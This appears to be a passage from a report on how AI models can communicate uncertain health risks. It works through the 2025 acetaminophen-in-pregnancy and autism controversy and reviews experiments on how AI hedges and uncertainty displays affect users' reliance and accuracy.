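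These results may conflict because people learned about the disagreement in different ways. In the Amsterdam experiment and in Schneider and colleagues' studies, a single message mentioned the disagreement. In the red meat study, participants saw the conflicting messages themselves and may have concluded that scientists in general don't know what they are doing. If so, an assistant could limit the damage by describing a dispute once, with the reason for it: "Scientists disagree about the rat studies, mainly over how much weight to give one large experiment." Describing every rival study in turn might do more harm, though none of these studies tested that.

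### Why "no evidence of harm" sounds like "evidence of no harm"

Interaksyon's *No evidence mobile phones cause brain cancer* (2026) is a news article about Elwood and Karipidis's overview. The headline is fair for brain cancer, because many large studies looked for an increase and didn't find one. But "no evidence" would also be true of 5G and tumours in rats if nobody had done an experiment. Elwood and Karipidis write that for many topics the evidence was too poor to either demonstrate a risk or rule one out.

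"No evidence" sounds reassuring because people reasonably assume that someone has looked. A person who says "there's no sign of your keys in the kitchen" has presumably searched the kitchen. How reassuring a failed search should be depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the chance, before any research, that a hazard is real, and *d* the chance that the research would detect it if it were. If we ignore false alarms, then after a study that finds nothing the chance that the hazard is real is

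*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose *p* is 10% and a study finds no harm. If the study would detect a real hazard nine times out of ten, *p* falls to about 1%, but if it would detect one only once in ten, *p* falls to about 9%. With no study at all, *p* stays at 10%. "No evidence of harm" accurately describes all three situations, but only the first gives a worried user much reason to relax.

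An assistant can avoid the problem by describing how researchers looked for harm and what they found. For example, it can say that large studies looked for more brain cancer in phone users and did not find it, which gives people a good reason for reassurance that they wouldn't have if nobody had tested it. The opposite mistake is to write that research has "not ruled out" a harm, as the CDC did with vaccines and autism, when extensive research has found no evidence of it.

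### How GRADE and Cochrane use "may" and "probably"

GRADE offers standard wording that separates a finding from confidence in it. Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical research, uses similar wording in its plain-language summaries. The middle column gives the definitions that Elwood and Karipidis report from the WHO reviews.

| Confidence | What it means | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
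| High | The true effect is highly likely to match the finding | "Exposure increases the risk" |
| Moderate | The true effect may match the finding | "Exposure probably increases the risk" |
| Low | The true effect may differ from the finding | "Exposure may increase the risk" |
| Very low | The true effect is highly likely to differ from the finding | "We do not know whether exposure increases the risk" |

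A writer who follows this scheme avoids the phrase "no evidence". If good studies found no increase, the writer says "exposure probably makes little or no difference", and if the studies are very poor or don't exist, "we do not know". The WHO reviewers' finding on brain cancer would become "Mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer."

A user may also have read that phone radiation is "possibly carcinogenic". The two statements are compatible, though they look contradictory to a layperson. IARC classified a hazard years ago on mixed evidence, and the newer reviewers rated what studies of people have found since. The word "may" is also ambiguous. In a GRADE sentence it means the evidence is weak, but in a drug leaflet "may affect up to 1 in 10 people" describes how often a well-established side effect occurs.

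Experiments on similar words suggest that many readers miss these distinctions. In a study by Wiedemann and colleagues, students saw about as much risk in a "likely" effect as in an established one. Readers of drug leaflets reacted little, if at all, when "may" replaced "will". Gretton and Mastroianni cite several studies in which "might" and "could" did not affect trust in the source. In another study, informal hedges such as "sort of" made a bad impression on people with weaker scientific reasoning, but "may" did not.

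So "may" probably does little harm, but readers may not take it as a comment on the evidence. These experiments did not use GRADE's full sentences or measure how good readers thought the evidence was, so they test this only indirectly. Schneider and colleagues' participants did react to a separate sentence stating that the evidence was low quality. An assistant that writes "may" would be wise to add such a sentence.

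### An invented range or no number at all

There is a case for giving a rough range even when the data don't support one. People who get no figure may make up their own, as McDowell and Kause's participants did, and readers trust a range more than a vague remark. Saying that some uncertainty can't be quantified can also make people less accepting of a message. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a study by Howe and others in which people were more accepting of a message about sea-level rise when it gave the full range of forecasts, but adding that scientists could not quantify all the uncertainty undid this effect.

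The case against giving an invented range is stronger. The research in favour of ranges tested real estimates, and people would trust an invented range in the same way without the evidence to justify it. Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that people who aren't told the quality of the evidence will use such a range as readily as a figure based on good evidence.

Refusing to invent a range doesn't mean leaving out every number. The New Zealand data give a real upper limit, with assumptions that researchers can check. It needs translating, because "15%" is a relative risk and could easily sound like a 15% chance of cancer. For a cancer that strikes 6 people in 100,000 each year, a 15% increase would mean about one extra case. An assistant could write:

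"Mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Large studies have looked for an increased risk and not found one, and brain cancer rates in New Zealand did not rise as phones became common. Nobody can give you a figure for the risk, because nobody has shown that the risk exists. A very small increase is still possible."

The assistant could add that a headset keeps the phone away from the user's head. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a Canadian study about an invented micro-organism in tap water whose danger was disputed. People trusted the government marginally more when it presented the danger as a potential risk and recommended precautions. But some users may interpret advice to take precautions as a sign that the danger is real.

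The herbal supplement lacks even an upper limit on the risk, so the assistant can only report the three cases of liver injury. But the user may not need a rate to decide. Giving up a phone is a large sacrifice to avoid a cancer risk that good studies have not found, whereas someone who gets little from a supplement would lose almost nothing by stopping it.

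## Acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has shown that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy causes autism, but AI assistants can give people figures on the question. Researchers in several countries have compared the number of autism diagnoses among children whose mothers took the drug during pregnancy with the number among children whose mothers did not.

Acetaminophen, called paracetamol in most countries and known to many Americans by the brand name Tylenol, relieves pain and lowers fever. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (2026), a US association of specialists in high-risk pregnancy, cites surveys in which up to 65% of pregnant people used it. Within days of each other in September 2025, the US president, two drug regulators, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the WHO made statements about its safety that ranged from unqualified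 warning to unqualified reassurance.

### The statements of September 2025

Fortune (2025) reports that President Donald Trump told pregnant women "Don't take Tylenol" around a dozen times at a White House briefing on 22 September 2025. *Paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy and autism risk*, a statement by the international obstetricians' federation FIGO, quotes his claim of a "very increased risk of autism". He made an exception for extremely high fever but otherwise told women "There's no downside" to avoiding the drug, according to Good Morning America.

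The administration's written texts were milder. The White House's *FACT* (2025), a web page from the same day, puts the word "FACT" before a claim that the drug "may cause" long-term neurological effects. It supports the claim mostly with "associations", meaning that autism was more common among children whose mothers had taken the drug.

Martin Makary, commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), hedged further in a letter to doctors. Makary (2025), in *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy*, wrote that the drug "may be associated with" a higher risk of autism, that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies contradict the link. He asked doctors to consider minimising its use for routine low-grade fevers. His "may" is oddly placed, because many studies had found an association, as he acknowledged, and the doubt was about whether the drug caused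 autism.

Makary was less careful on television. He reportedly told Fox News that there was overwhelming evidence of a causal relationship, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. The FDA press release of 22 September contradicted that claim and added that "the choice still belongs with parents".

Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), replied the same day in *ACOG Affirms Safety and Benefits of Acetaminophen during Pregnancy* (2025). He wrote that no reputable study had concluded that the drug causes neurodevelopmental disorders, and called its role in pregnancy "safe". According to Michigan Public (2025), the European Medicines Agency said that the available evidence showed "no link". On 24 September, the WHO (2025) said that there was "no conclusive scientific evidence" of a link and that extensive research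 had found "no consistent association".

| Source | Claim about autism | Form | On leaving fever untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, speaking | "Very increased risk" | Flat warning | "No downside", except in extremely high fever |
| White House page | The drug "may cause" harm | Verbal hedge, with "FACT" in front | Nothing |
| Makary, letter | "May be associated"; cause not established | Verbal hedge and evidence quality statement | Most short-term fevers need no medicine |
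| Fleischman | No reputable study shows cause; the drug is safe | Flat reassurance, with reasons | Far more dangerous than any theoretical risk from the drug |
| WHO | No conclusive evidence, no consistent association | Evidence quality statement | Nothing |

None of the four written texts gives the chance of autism with and without the drug. The WHO mentions that 1 in 127 people worldwide have autism, but that figure covers everyone. A pregnant woman who read all four would know that experts disagreed with the government, or that the government disagreed with itself, but she would not know whether the dispute was about 1 child in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

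The practical advice differed less than the headlines did. The White House page quotes a 2021 consensus statement that recommended "the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time". The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine gives almost the same advice and recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, notes that no professional organisation has endorsed the 2021 statement and that critics say it misrepresents studies, although the critics agree with its advice on dose.

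### Confounding, and why researchers compare siblings

Women who take acetaminophen during pregnancy have usually had a fever, a migraine or some other pain, and the illness itself may affect the fetus. They may also differ genetically from women who don't take it. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a review, discusses a study in which a mother's odds of taking acetaminophen late in pregnancy were 11% higher for each standard deviation of higher genetic risk for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Children inherit some of that genetic risk whether or not their mother takes the drug.

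Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. It affects both who takes the drug and which children get a diagnosis, so it can make a harmless drug look harmful. Suppose the drug does nothing. In families prone to autism, 60 children in 1,000 get a diagnosis, compared with 20 in 1,000 in other families. Now suppose that 300 of every 1,000 mothers who take the drug come from prone families, but only 200 of every 1,000 who don't take it. The expected numbers of diagnoses are

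users: 300 × 0.06 + 700 × 0.02 = 32

non-users: 200 × 0.06 + 800 × 0.02 = 28

The relative risk in this example is 32/28, or 1.14, even though the drug harmed nobody. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine reports that pooled analyses of the real studies found average relative risks of 1.1 to 1.2 for autism, so confounding no stronger than this could explain the whole link.

Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured. Brian Lee, senior author of a large Swedish study, told The Transmitter that nobody can capture all the reasons someone takes acetaminophen, so a statistical model can't adjust for all of them. His team therefore also compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share many of their genes and usually a home. In the example, two siblings from a prone family would each have a 6% chance of a diagnosis with or without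 the drug, so the false link would disappear.

Sibling comparisons don't remove every difference between pregnancies, such as a high fever in only one of them. But that would tend to make the drug look harmful, so it is a poor explanation for studies that find no difference. Mistakes about who took the drug are a more serious problem because they blur the two groups together and can hide a real effect. The method also draws on fewer families, so its results are less precise.

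### The evidence before and after the warning

The Swedish study appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, more than a year before the briefing. It covered nearly 2.5 million children born between 1995 and 2019. Midwives had asked the mothers about their medicines during pregnancy, so the mothers did not have to remember years later, perhaps after a child's diagnosis, what they had taken. Children whose mothers took acetaminophen were slightly more likely to have autism than other children, but the difference disappeared in comparisons between siblings. Lee described the siblings as having "the exact same" risk, which is a little stronger than any study can show.

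By September 2025, many studies had reported a small link, and a very large one had offered a good explanation for it. The White House page cited the studies that reported a link but not the large one. It quoted Andrea Baccarelli, the Harvard dean whose team had reviewed the research and found "evidence of an association". Fleischman objected that the reviewed studies shared weaknesses, such as unreliable reports of drug use and no control for confounders.

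Later research has mostly strengthened the case against a causal link. In November 2025, the BMJ published an umbrella review of nine earlier reviews. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* summarises its result as no association. That is hard to reconcile with the pooled relative risks of 1.1 to 1.2, unless "association" means one that remains after properly adjusting for confounding. The distinction matters when repeating the result, because a sceptical reader can easily find the studies that did report an association. A Lancet review followed in January 2026. Gizmodo describes two recent reviews, one from that month, as finding no compelling evidence of cause and effect.

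In April 2026, researchers at Copenhagen University Hospital reported on more than 1.5 million Danish children born between 1997 and 2022. They had started the study because of Trump's remarks. After they adjusted for differences between the mothers, the relative risk of autism was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.12. Among siblings it was 1.09, from 0.91 to 1.27. (Both figures are strictly hazard ratios, which also take into account how long researchers followed each child.)

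A study from Hong Kong followed in June. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD* reports that its sibling comparison of 124,333 children also found no increased risk of autism. In an accompanying commentary, Lee and Viktor Ahlqvist cited similar findings from Japan, Norway, Sweden and Taiwan and concluded that the drug is unlikely to increase the risk. Lee is not a neutral judge of his own study, but several other teams had reached the same result by then.

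The Danish and Hong Kong studies share a weakness. Both identified users from prescriptions, although people can buy acetaminophen without one. Only 2.1% of the Danish children counted as exposed, compared with the 65% of pregnant people who reported using the drug in some surveys. Many mothers in the "unexposed" group must have taken it too. If a share *u* of that group really took the drug, and the drug multiplies the risk of autism by *R*, the study would find a relative risk of

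*R* / (1 − *u* + *uR*)

If *u* is one half, a true relative risk of 1.27 would appear as 1.12, the top of the Danish interval. The Danish study may therefore rule out less than it seems to. The correction is smaller if, as seems likely, women with a prescription took much more of the drug than women who bought a packet for a headache. The Swedish study is useful partly because it did not depend on prescriptions alone.

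### One result in several forms

An assistant reporting the Danish result would first have to choose between relative and absolute risk. The raw absolute risks are no use here. Among children whose mothers had a prescription for acetaminophen, 1.8% were diagnosed with autism, compared with 3.0% of the others, so the drug would seem to prevent four in ten diagnoses. The groups must have differed in some way that the researchers' adjustment accounted for, possibly in age, since a three-year-old has had less time to be diagnosed than a fifteen-year-old.

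A fairer method is to take the 3.0%, or 30 in 1,000, as the risk without the drug and multiply it by the adjusted relative risk.

| Form | All children | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Relative risk as a range | 0.95 to 1.12 | 0.91 to 1.27 |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 with the drug (30 without) | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| The same as a range | 28.5 to 33.6 | 27.3 to 38.1 |
| Difference per 1,000 | 0.9 more | 2.7 more |
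| The same as a range | 1.5 fewer to 3.6 more | 2.7 fewer to 8.1 more |

"Up to 12% higher" and "up to 4 more in 1,000" describe the same finding, but the first sounds much worse. Neither is a good summary by itself, because both leave out that the best estimate is close to no difference and that the range includes a lower risk.

The Danish researchers concluded from the comparison of all children that an increase of more than 12% is unlikely. The sibling comparison handles confounding better but is less precise, so its interval extends to an increase of 27%. A writer who cites the sibling comparison as the strongest evidence and then gives 12% as the limit has taken the more reassuring part of each analysis.

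Even the older studies look less alarming in absolute terms. A relative risk of 1.1 to 1.2 would mean 3 to 6 extra diagnoses per 1,000 children if the drug caused the whole increase. More than 990 of every 1,000 children would be unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with a "very increased risk". The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine advises doctors to make a similar point, but it calls the absolute risk "low" without giving a number. Readers of drug leaflets took "rare" to mean about one chance in ten, so some patients may well misunderstand "low".

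An assistant could write:

"Acetaminophen in pregnancy probably doesn't cause autism. In a Danish study, about 30 in 1,000 children whose mothers had no prescription for the drug were diagnosed with autism. For children whose mothers had a prescription, the comparable figure was about 31, and could be anywhere from 28 to 34. The study could not count women who bought the drug without a prescription, but studies that compared siblings also found no clear increase."

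The starting figure varies because doctors diagnose autism more often in some countries and periods than in others. If the starting figure is the WHO's worldwide 1 in 127, or about 8 in 1,000, a 12% increase would mean only about one extra diagnosis per 1,000. An American user might want an American starting figure, but an assistant that uses one should make clear that it has combined figures from two sources.

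### The harm of untreated fever

A pregnant woman deciding whether to take acetaminophen needs to know the risks of not taking it as well as any risk of autism. According to the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, untreated fever in the first trimester is an established cause of fetal harm, associated with birth defects and miscarriage. Fever during labour is associated with sepsis and other serious problems in the newborn. 6abc's *Why experts say Trump's 'tough it out' advice to pregnant women poses* adds preterm birth and high blood pressure, citing the CDC and the March of Dimes, a charity for the health of mothers and babies.

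The alternatives to acetaminophen are worse. Ibuprofen and similar drugs can damage the fetus's kidneys and reduce the fluid around it, and opioids can cause withdrawal symptoms in the newborn. In his letter, Makary calls acetaminophen the safest over-the-counter option and warns about aspirin and ibuprofen. The FDA's press release says that high fevers can harm the fetus, but the letter doesn't mention any risk from fever. Doctors who read only the letter were therefore told about the drug's possible harm but not about this reason for prescribing it.

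Neither the Society nor ACOG gives an absolute risk for untreated fever, so readers have to compare a number for the drug with the word "serious" for the fever. As a rough test, if the drug caused one extra case of autism per 1,000 users, as the central Danish figure would imply, treating the fever would have to prevent at least one comparably serious harm per 1,000 women to be worthwhile. At the top of the Danish range, it would have to prevent about four. Whether treatment meets this threshold plausibly depends on the fever, and the case for treatment is much stronger for a high fever in week six than for a mild one in week thirty.

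Much of the research on fever is observational too. Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted after Trump falsely linked the medicine* (2026) mentions that fevers during pregnancy have been linked to autism. Confounding could produce both this link and the one with acetaminophen, since families prone to illness may differ in other ways. An assistant that dismissed the acetaminophen link as mere association but warned that fever causes autism would be applying a double standard. The evidence on birth defects and miscarriage is a better reason to recommend treating a fever.

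### What happened in emergency rooms

CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* reports that Google searches combining acetaminophen with autism and pregnancy were 1,322% above the expected level in the two weeks after the briefing, or more than 4.3 million extra searches. Searches for ibuprofen also rose. The Yale researchers who measured this suspect that people were either confused or looking for alternatives. The second would be worrying, because ibuprofen can harm a fetus. The researchers did not look at what people asked chatbots.

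In a research letter in the Lancet, Jeremy Faust of Harvard and Michael Barnett of Brown University examined whether treatment changed. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend before an event forward and compares it with what happened afterward. HealthDay (2026) reports that the data covered 88,857 emergency visits by pregnant patients aged 15 to 44 between 22 September and 7 December 2025, though Scientific American gives the same figure as a number of patients. Doctors ordered acetaminophen for these patients 10% less often than expected, or 22.5 fewer orders per 1,000 visits. Orders did not change significantly across 853,216 visits by women of the same age who were not pregnant.

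Those figures imply that orders fell from about 225 to just over 200 per 1,000 visits, or roughly 2,000 fewer orders in the hospitals studied. The drop was larger at first. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* puts it at 16% over the first month, with a peak of 20% in the third week. EMARKETER's *Tylenol use dropped among pregnant women after Trump administration autism claims* notes that orders were returning to normal by December.

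The steady rate among women who were not pregnant makes a drug shortage or a change in hospital policy an unlikely explanation. The timing also points to the briefing, though a study of this kind can't prove that it was the cause, or show which words were responsible. The records don't show whether patients refused the drug or doctors stopped offering it. Patients had heard "Don't take Tylenol" on the news, while doctors had also received a letter asking them to consider minimising the drug for mild fevers. Orders would have fallen if doctors followed the hedged letter or if frightened patients refused the drug.

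Barnett and Faust think the briefing had more influence because the FDA's written corrections attracted comparatively little media attention. The effect could have come from the flat wording, the dozen repetitions, the publicity or the president's authority. Only an experiment that gave different women different wordings from the same speaker could separate these causes. An assistant has no comparable platform, so 10% is not a good estimate of the effect of a flat warning from ChatGPT.

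Faust told Scientific American that thousands of women went without treatment for fever or pain. The study doesn't establish that, because some of them may have received another drug. It also didn't assess whether anyone was harmed, and it left out women deciding about Tylenol at home, as NPR (2026) points out. Those women may have reacted more strongly than women in an emergency room, who could ask a doctor.

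The same briefing promoted leucovorin, a form of folate, as a treatment for autism. New prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose to 71% above the expected level. Leucovorin had very rarely been prescribed before, so this was a smaller change in absolute terms than the 10% fall in acetaminophen orders. The rise was 17.5 prescriptions per 100,000 visits, or about 1,500 over the 8.6 million visits in the data, compared with 2,000 missing orders for acetaminophen.

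Another paper in Pediatrics also found that fewer pregnant women took acetaminophen after the briefing. It reported an even larger increase in leucovorin prescriptions for children up to the age of 10, from 385 a week to 5,575, or 1,348%. But the 385 figure is from February 2025, when the drug first received media coverage, so part of the increase may have come before the briefing.

### What people believed

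KFF asked Americans in September 2025 whether taking Tylenol during pregnancy increases the risk of autism in the child. EMARKETER reports that 4% answered "definitely true", about 30% "probably true", about 30% "probably false", and 35% "definitely false".

Flat statements from both sides had therefore left most people unsure. We can't tell how much the briefing contributed, because the poll has no figure from before it. The respondents were also general consumers, few of whom would have been deciding whether to take the drug while pregnant.

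A pregnant woman can think Tylenol probably doesn't cause autism and still avoid it. If she believes there is a one in five chance that it does, and that there is "no downside" to going without it, refusing is the sensible choice. The false statement about fever may therefore have changed behaviour as much as the overstated one about autism, though none of the studies tested this. If so, an assistant that corrects only the claim about autism may not change what a worried user does.

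Flat reassurance can lose trust if the evidence later changes, as the vaccine experiments showed. So far, the studies published since Fleischman called acetaminophen "safe" have mostly supported him. He also gave his reasons, which readers could check against the later research.

### A test of ChatGPT-5

Erick Holder and colleagues at the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio tested how ChatGPT-5 advised a user who appeared to be pregnant. They asked about the safety of acetaminophen, including questions about autism and dosing, and compared the answers with guidance from ACOG and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine. Holder presented the results at ACOG's annual meeting in May 2026.

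*How does AI handle questions about acetaminophen use in pregnancy?* (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026) reports that the answers were medically accurate and clearer than the researchers had expected. ChatGPT gave a maximum of 3,000 mg a day, recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, and referred the user to both professional bodies. Its limit was more cautious than the Society's usual maximum of 4,000 mg for healthy adults. Either limit protects only users who count acetaminophen from every source, and the Society warns that many cold and flu remedies contain it.

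The result is encouraging, but a handful of good answers would say little about how often ChatGPT gets this right. Suppose a researcher tried five prompts and all five answers were good. If the assistant gave a bad answer 45% of the time, five good ones in a row would still happen about once in 20 tests, since

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

That calculation also assumes the prompts were a random sample of what pregnant users ask. Real users may mention a fever of 39.5 °C, or say they have already taken the drug for a month and are frightened.

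Agreement with professional guidance is also a loose standard for judging wording. Fleischman's "safe" and the Society's more careful conclusion, that current evidence does not support a causal relationship, would both meet it, although they convey different amounts of doubt. The researchers assessed the answers themselves, so the test doesn't show what a pregnant woman would have understood or whether she would have treated her fever. Holder warned that an assistant may pick up misinformation from social media and news outlets. The assistant has little opportunity to repeat any when asked for the maximum dose, but more when asked whether the president was right.

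## Experiments on assistants that say "I'm not sure"

Holder and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answers themselves, but other researchers have given AI answers to laypeople and measured whether the laypeople believed them. Most of these experiments test whether expressing model uncertainty, the assistant's uncertainty about its own answer, reduces overreliance.

### Eight medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 US adults answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. All participants could look things up elsewhere.

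One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges.

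| Outcome | No hedge | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's unclear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | |

The first-person hedge reduced overreliance but did not come close to eliminating it. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no hedges were correct 33% of the time, people who saw "I'm not sure" 48%, and people without the AI 65%. One likely reason is that the AI's answer took the place of a search. In the group without AI, 93% of answers drew on people's own internet searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

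The evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's unclear" is weak. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedges directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. People who saw it agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, while people who saw the first-person hedge agreed with 79.5% and 73.4%. The first-person group was also more accurate than the no-hedge group on answers that carried no hedge, which may be because reading "I'm not sure" a few times made people warier of the AI in general.

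The two hedges differed clearly in how they affected people's willingness to use the system again. First-person hedges lowered it, although people rated the AI as no less competent or honest, and one participant called the AI "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not lower it. It is sensible to be less willing to use an AI that is wrong half the time, but the same reaction to a reliable assistant could send people to a worse source. A company that cared mainly about keeping its users would have a reason to choose "it's unclear", even though there is weaker evidence that this wording protects them.

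### Why a better AI might gain less from hedging

A hedge makes people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers, separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, the first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the impersonal hedge by about 15. When the AI was right, the first-person hedge lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the impersonal hedge by about 12.

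If *w* is the chance that an answer is wrong, a hedge on that answer improves accuracy on average when

*w* × gain > (1 − *w*) × loss

With these figures, the first-person hedge improves people's accuracy when *w* is above about 30%, and the impersonal hedge does so when *w* is above about 43%. In the experiment *w* was 50%, so both helped. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and still hedged at random, people's accuracy on the hedged answers would fall by about 3 percentage points with the first-person hedge and 10 with the impersonal one.

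These estimates are rough because each group had only about 90 people. Comparing whole groups also makes hedging look better, since people who saw first-person hedges did no worse on the questions the AI got right than people who saw none. By that comparison, a more accurate AI would shrink the benefit of hedging but not reverse it. Either way, an assistant that is usually right has little to gain from adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

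The thresholds also treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, though in health they often aren't. Someone who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together may end up in hospital, while someone who doubts a correct answer may only lose ten minutes checking it. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, the threshold for the first-person hedge falls from about 30% to about 4%, so it would be reasonable to hedge an answer that is very probably right.

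Compared with having no AI, seeing the AI's unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by about 11 points when the answers were right and lowered it by about 32 when they were wrong. By the same arithmetic, the AI would have to be right about three times in four for people to do better with it than without it. The researchers picked questions that Copilot often got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that people were generally better off without Copilot.

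### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities, but users normally can't. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with how confident 301 people were in the models' answers after reading the models' explanations. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now old.

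In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models had assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations had more confidence in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely mistakes that did not reach readers. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

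Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy.

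However, this did not help them choose better answers. In the exam experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell which answers to doubt but knew too little about the subject to choose better ones.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could search the web, and the first-person hedge did raise accuracy. The two results together may mean that a hedge helps when the user has a better source to consult. If so, an assistant that is unsure about a drug interaction should name a source to check, such as the leaflet or a pharmacist, although neither experiment tested this.

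Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answer without making them better at spotting mistakes. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, which is short for today's assistants. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure" and follows it with six fluent paragraphs, the length may restore some of the confidence that the hedge reduced.

Recent evidence casts doubt on whether assistants can place their hedges this well. Moore's *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which hedging words did not reliably track a model's certainty.

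### Doubt about the whole answer, a step or a word

Users can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which part is doubtful. One question in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was whether deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The correct answer was no, but the AI answered "Yes" and called such clots a "serious side effect". The error was to treat a serious side effect as a common one. In the hedged versions, "I'm not sure, but it seems like" came before the correct statement that the clots are serious.

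More precise marking might seem to be the solution. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 US adults, nearly all of whom had degrees. The participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model, GPT-4o mini, that was again right on half of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the other three saw one of these displays:

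- **Whole answer:** a bar with a single percentage for the entire response.
- **Each step:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Each word:** red shading that was darker where the model had been less certain of the word.

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to right answers. They suggest that marking individual words reassures readers, who may see three red words in a paragraph and conclude that the rest is sound. The shading reflects the model's uncertainty about each word rather than the truth of the sentence. A word can be shaded just because a synonym would have done as well, and words in a false sentence can be left unshaded.

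The step-by-step diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. One participant said the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

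The single percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers but had no significant effect on agreement or checking. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups.

This is good evidence that showing more uncertainty can backfire, but weaker evidence about how detailed the marking should be. The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the percentages, and only the diagram laid out arguments on both sides. People may have checked less because they had more to read. The researchers also left the model's often overconfident percentages mostly unchanged. A bar showing 10% uncertainty beside a wrong answer is closer to an endorsement than a hedge, which may be why it did not reduce agreement as "I'm not sure" had.

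The participants were also fairly sceptical from the start. When the AI's answers included no hedge, they agreed with them 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the 2023 experiment, and many said they knew that AI makes mistakes. The difference could also come from the questions or from the search panel that Villavicencio and colleagues put next to each answer. If people really have become more sceptical, there is now less overreliance for a hedge to reduce.

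### Saying what the doubt is about

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that marks and ranks the claims in a long answer that most need checking. For each claim, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both to check AI-written texts about people's lives, historical events or science, and could make only five checks per text.

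With the simpler labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on claims that turned out to be correct, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in about 22 minutes instead of 29, and found the work less demanding. They correctly judged whether the checked claims were true 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler labels, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

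One participant complained about ordinary confidence labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The same objection applies to "I'm not sure" before an answer about a drug. The assistant could be unsure of the dose, the name of the drug or whether the side effect exists, and a user would check each one differently. Adding a few words, as in "I'm not sure how common this is," would show the user what to look up.

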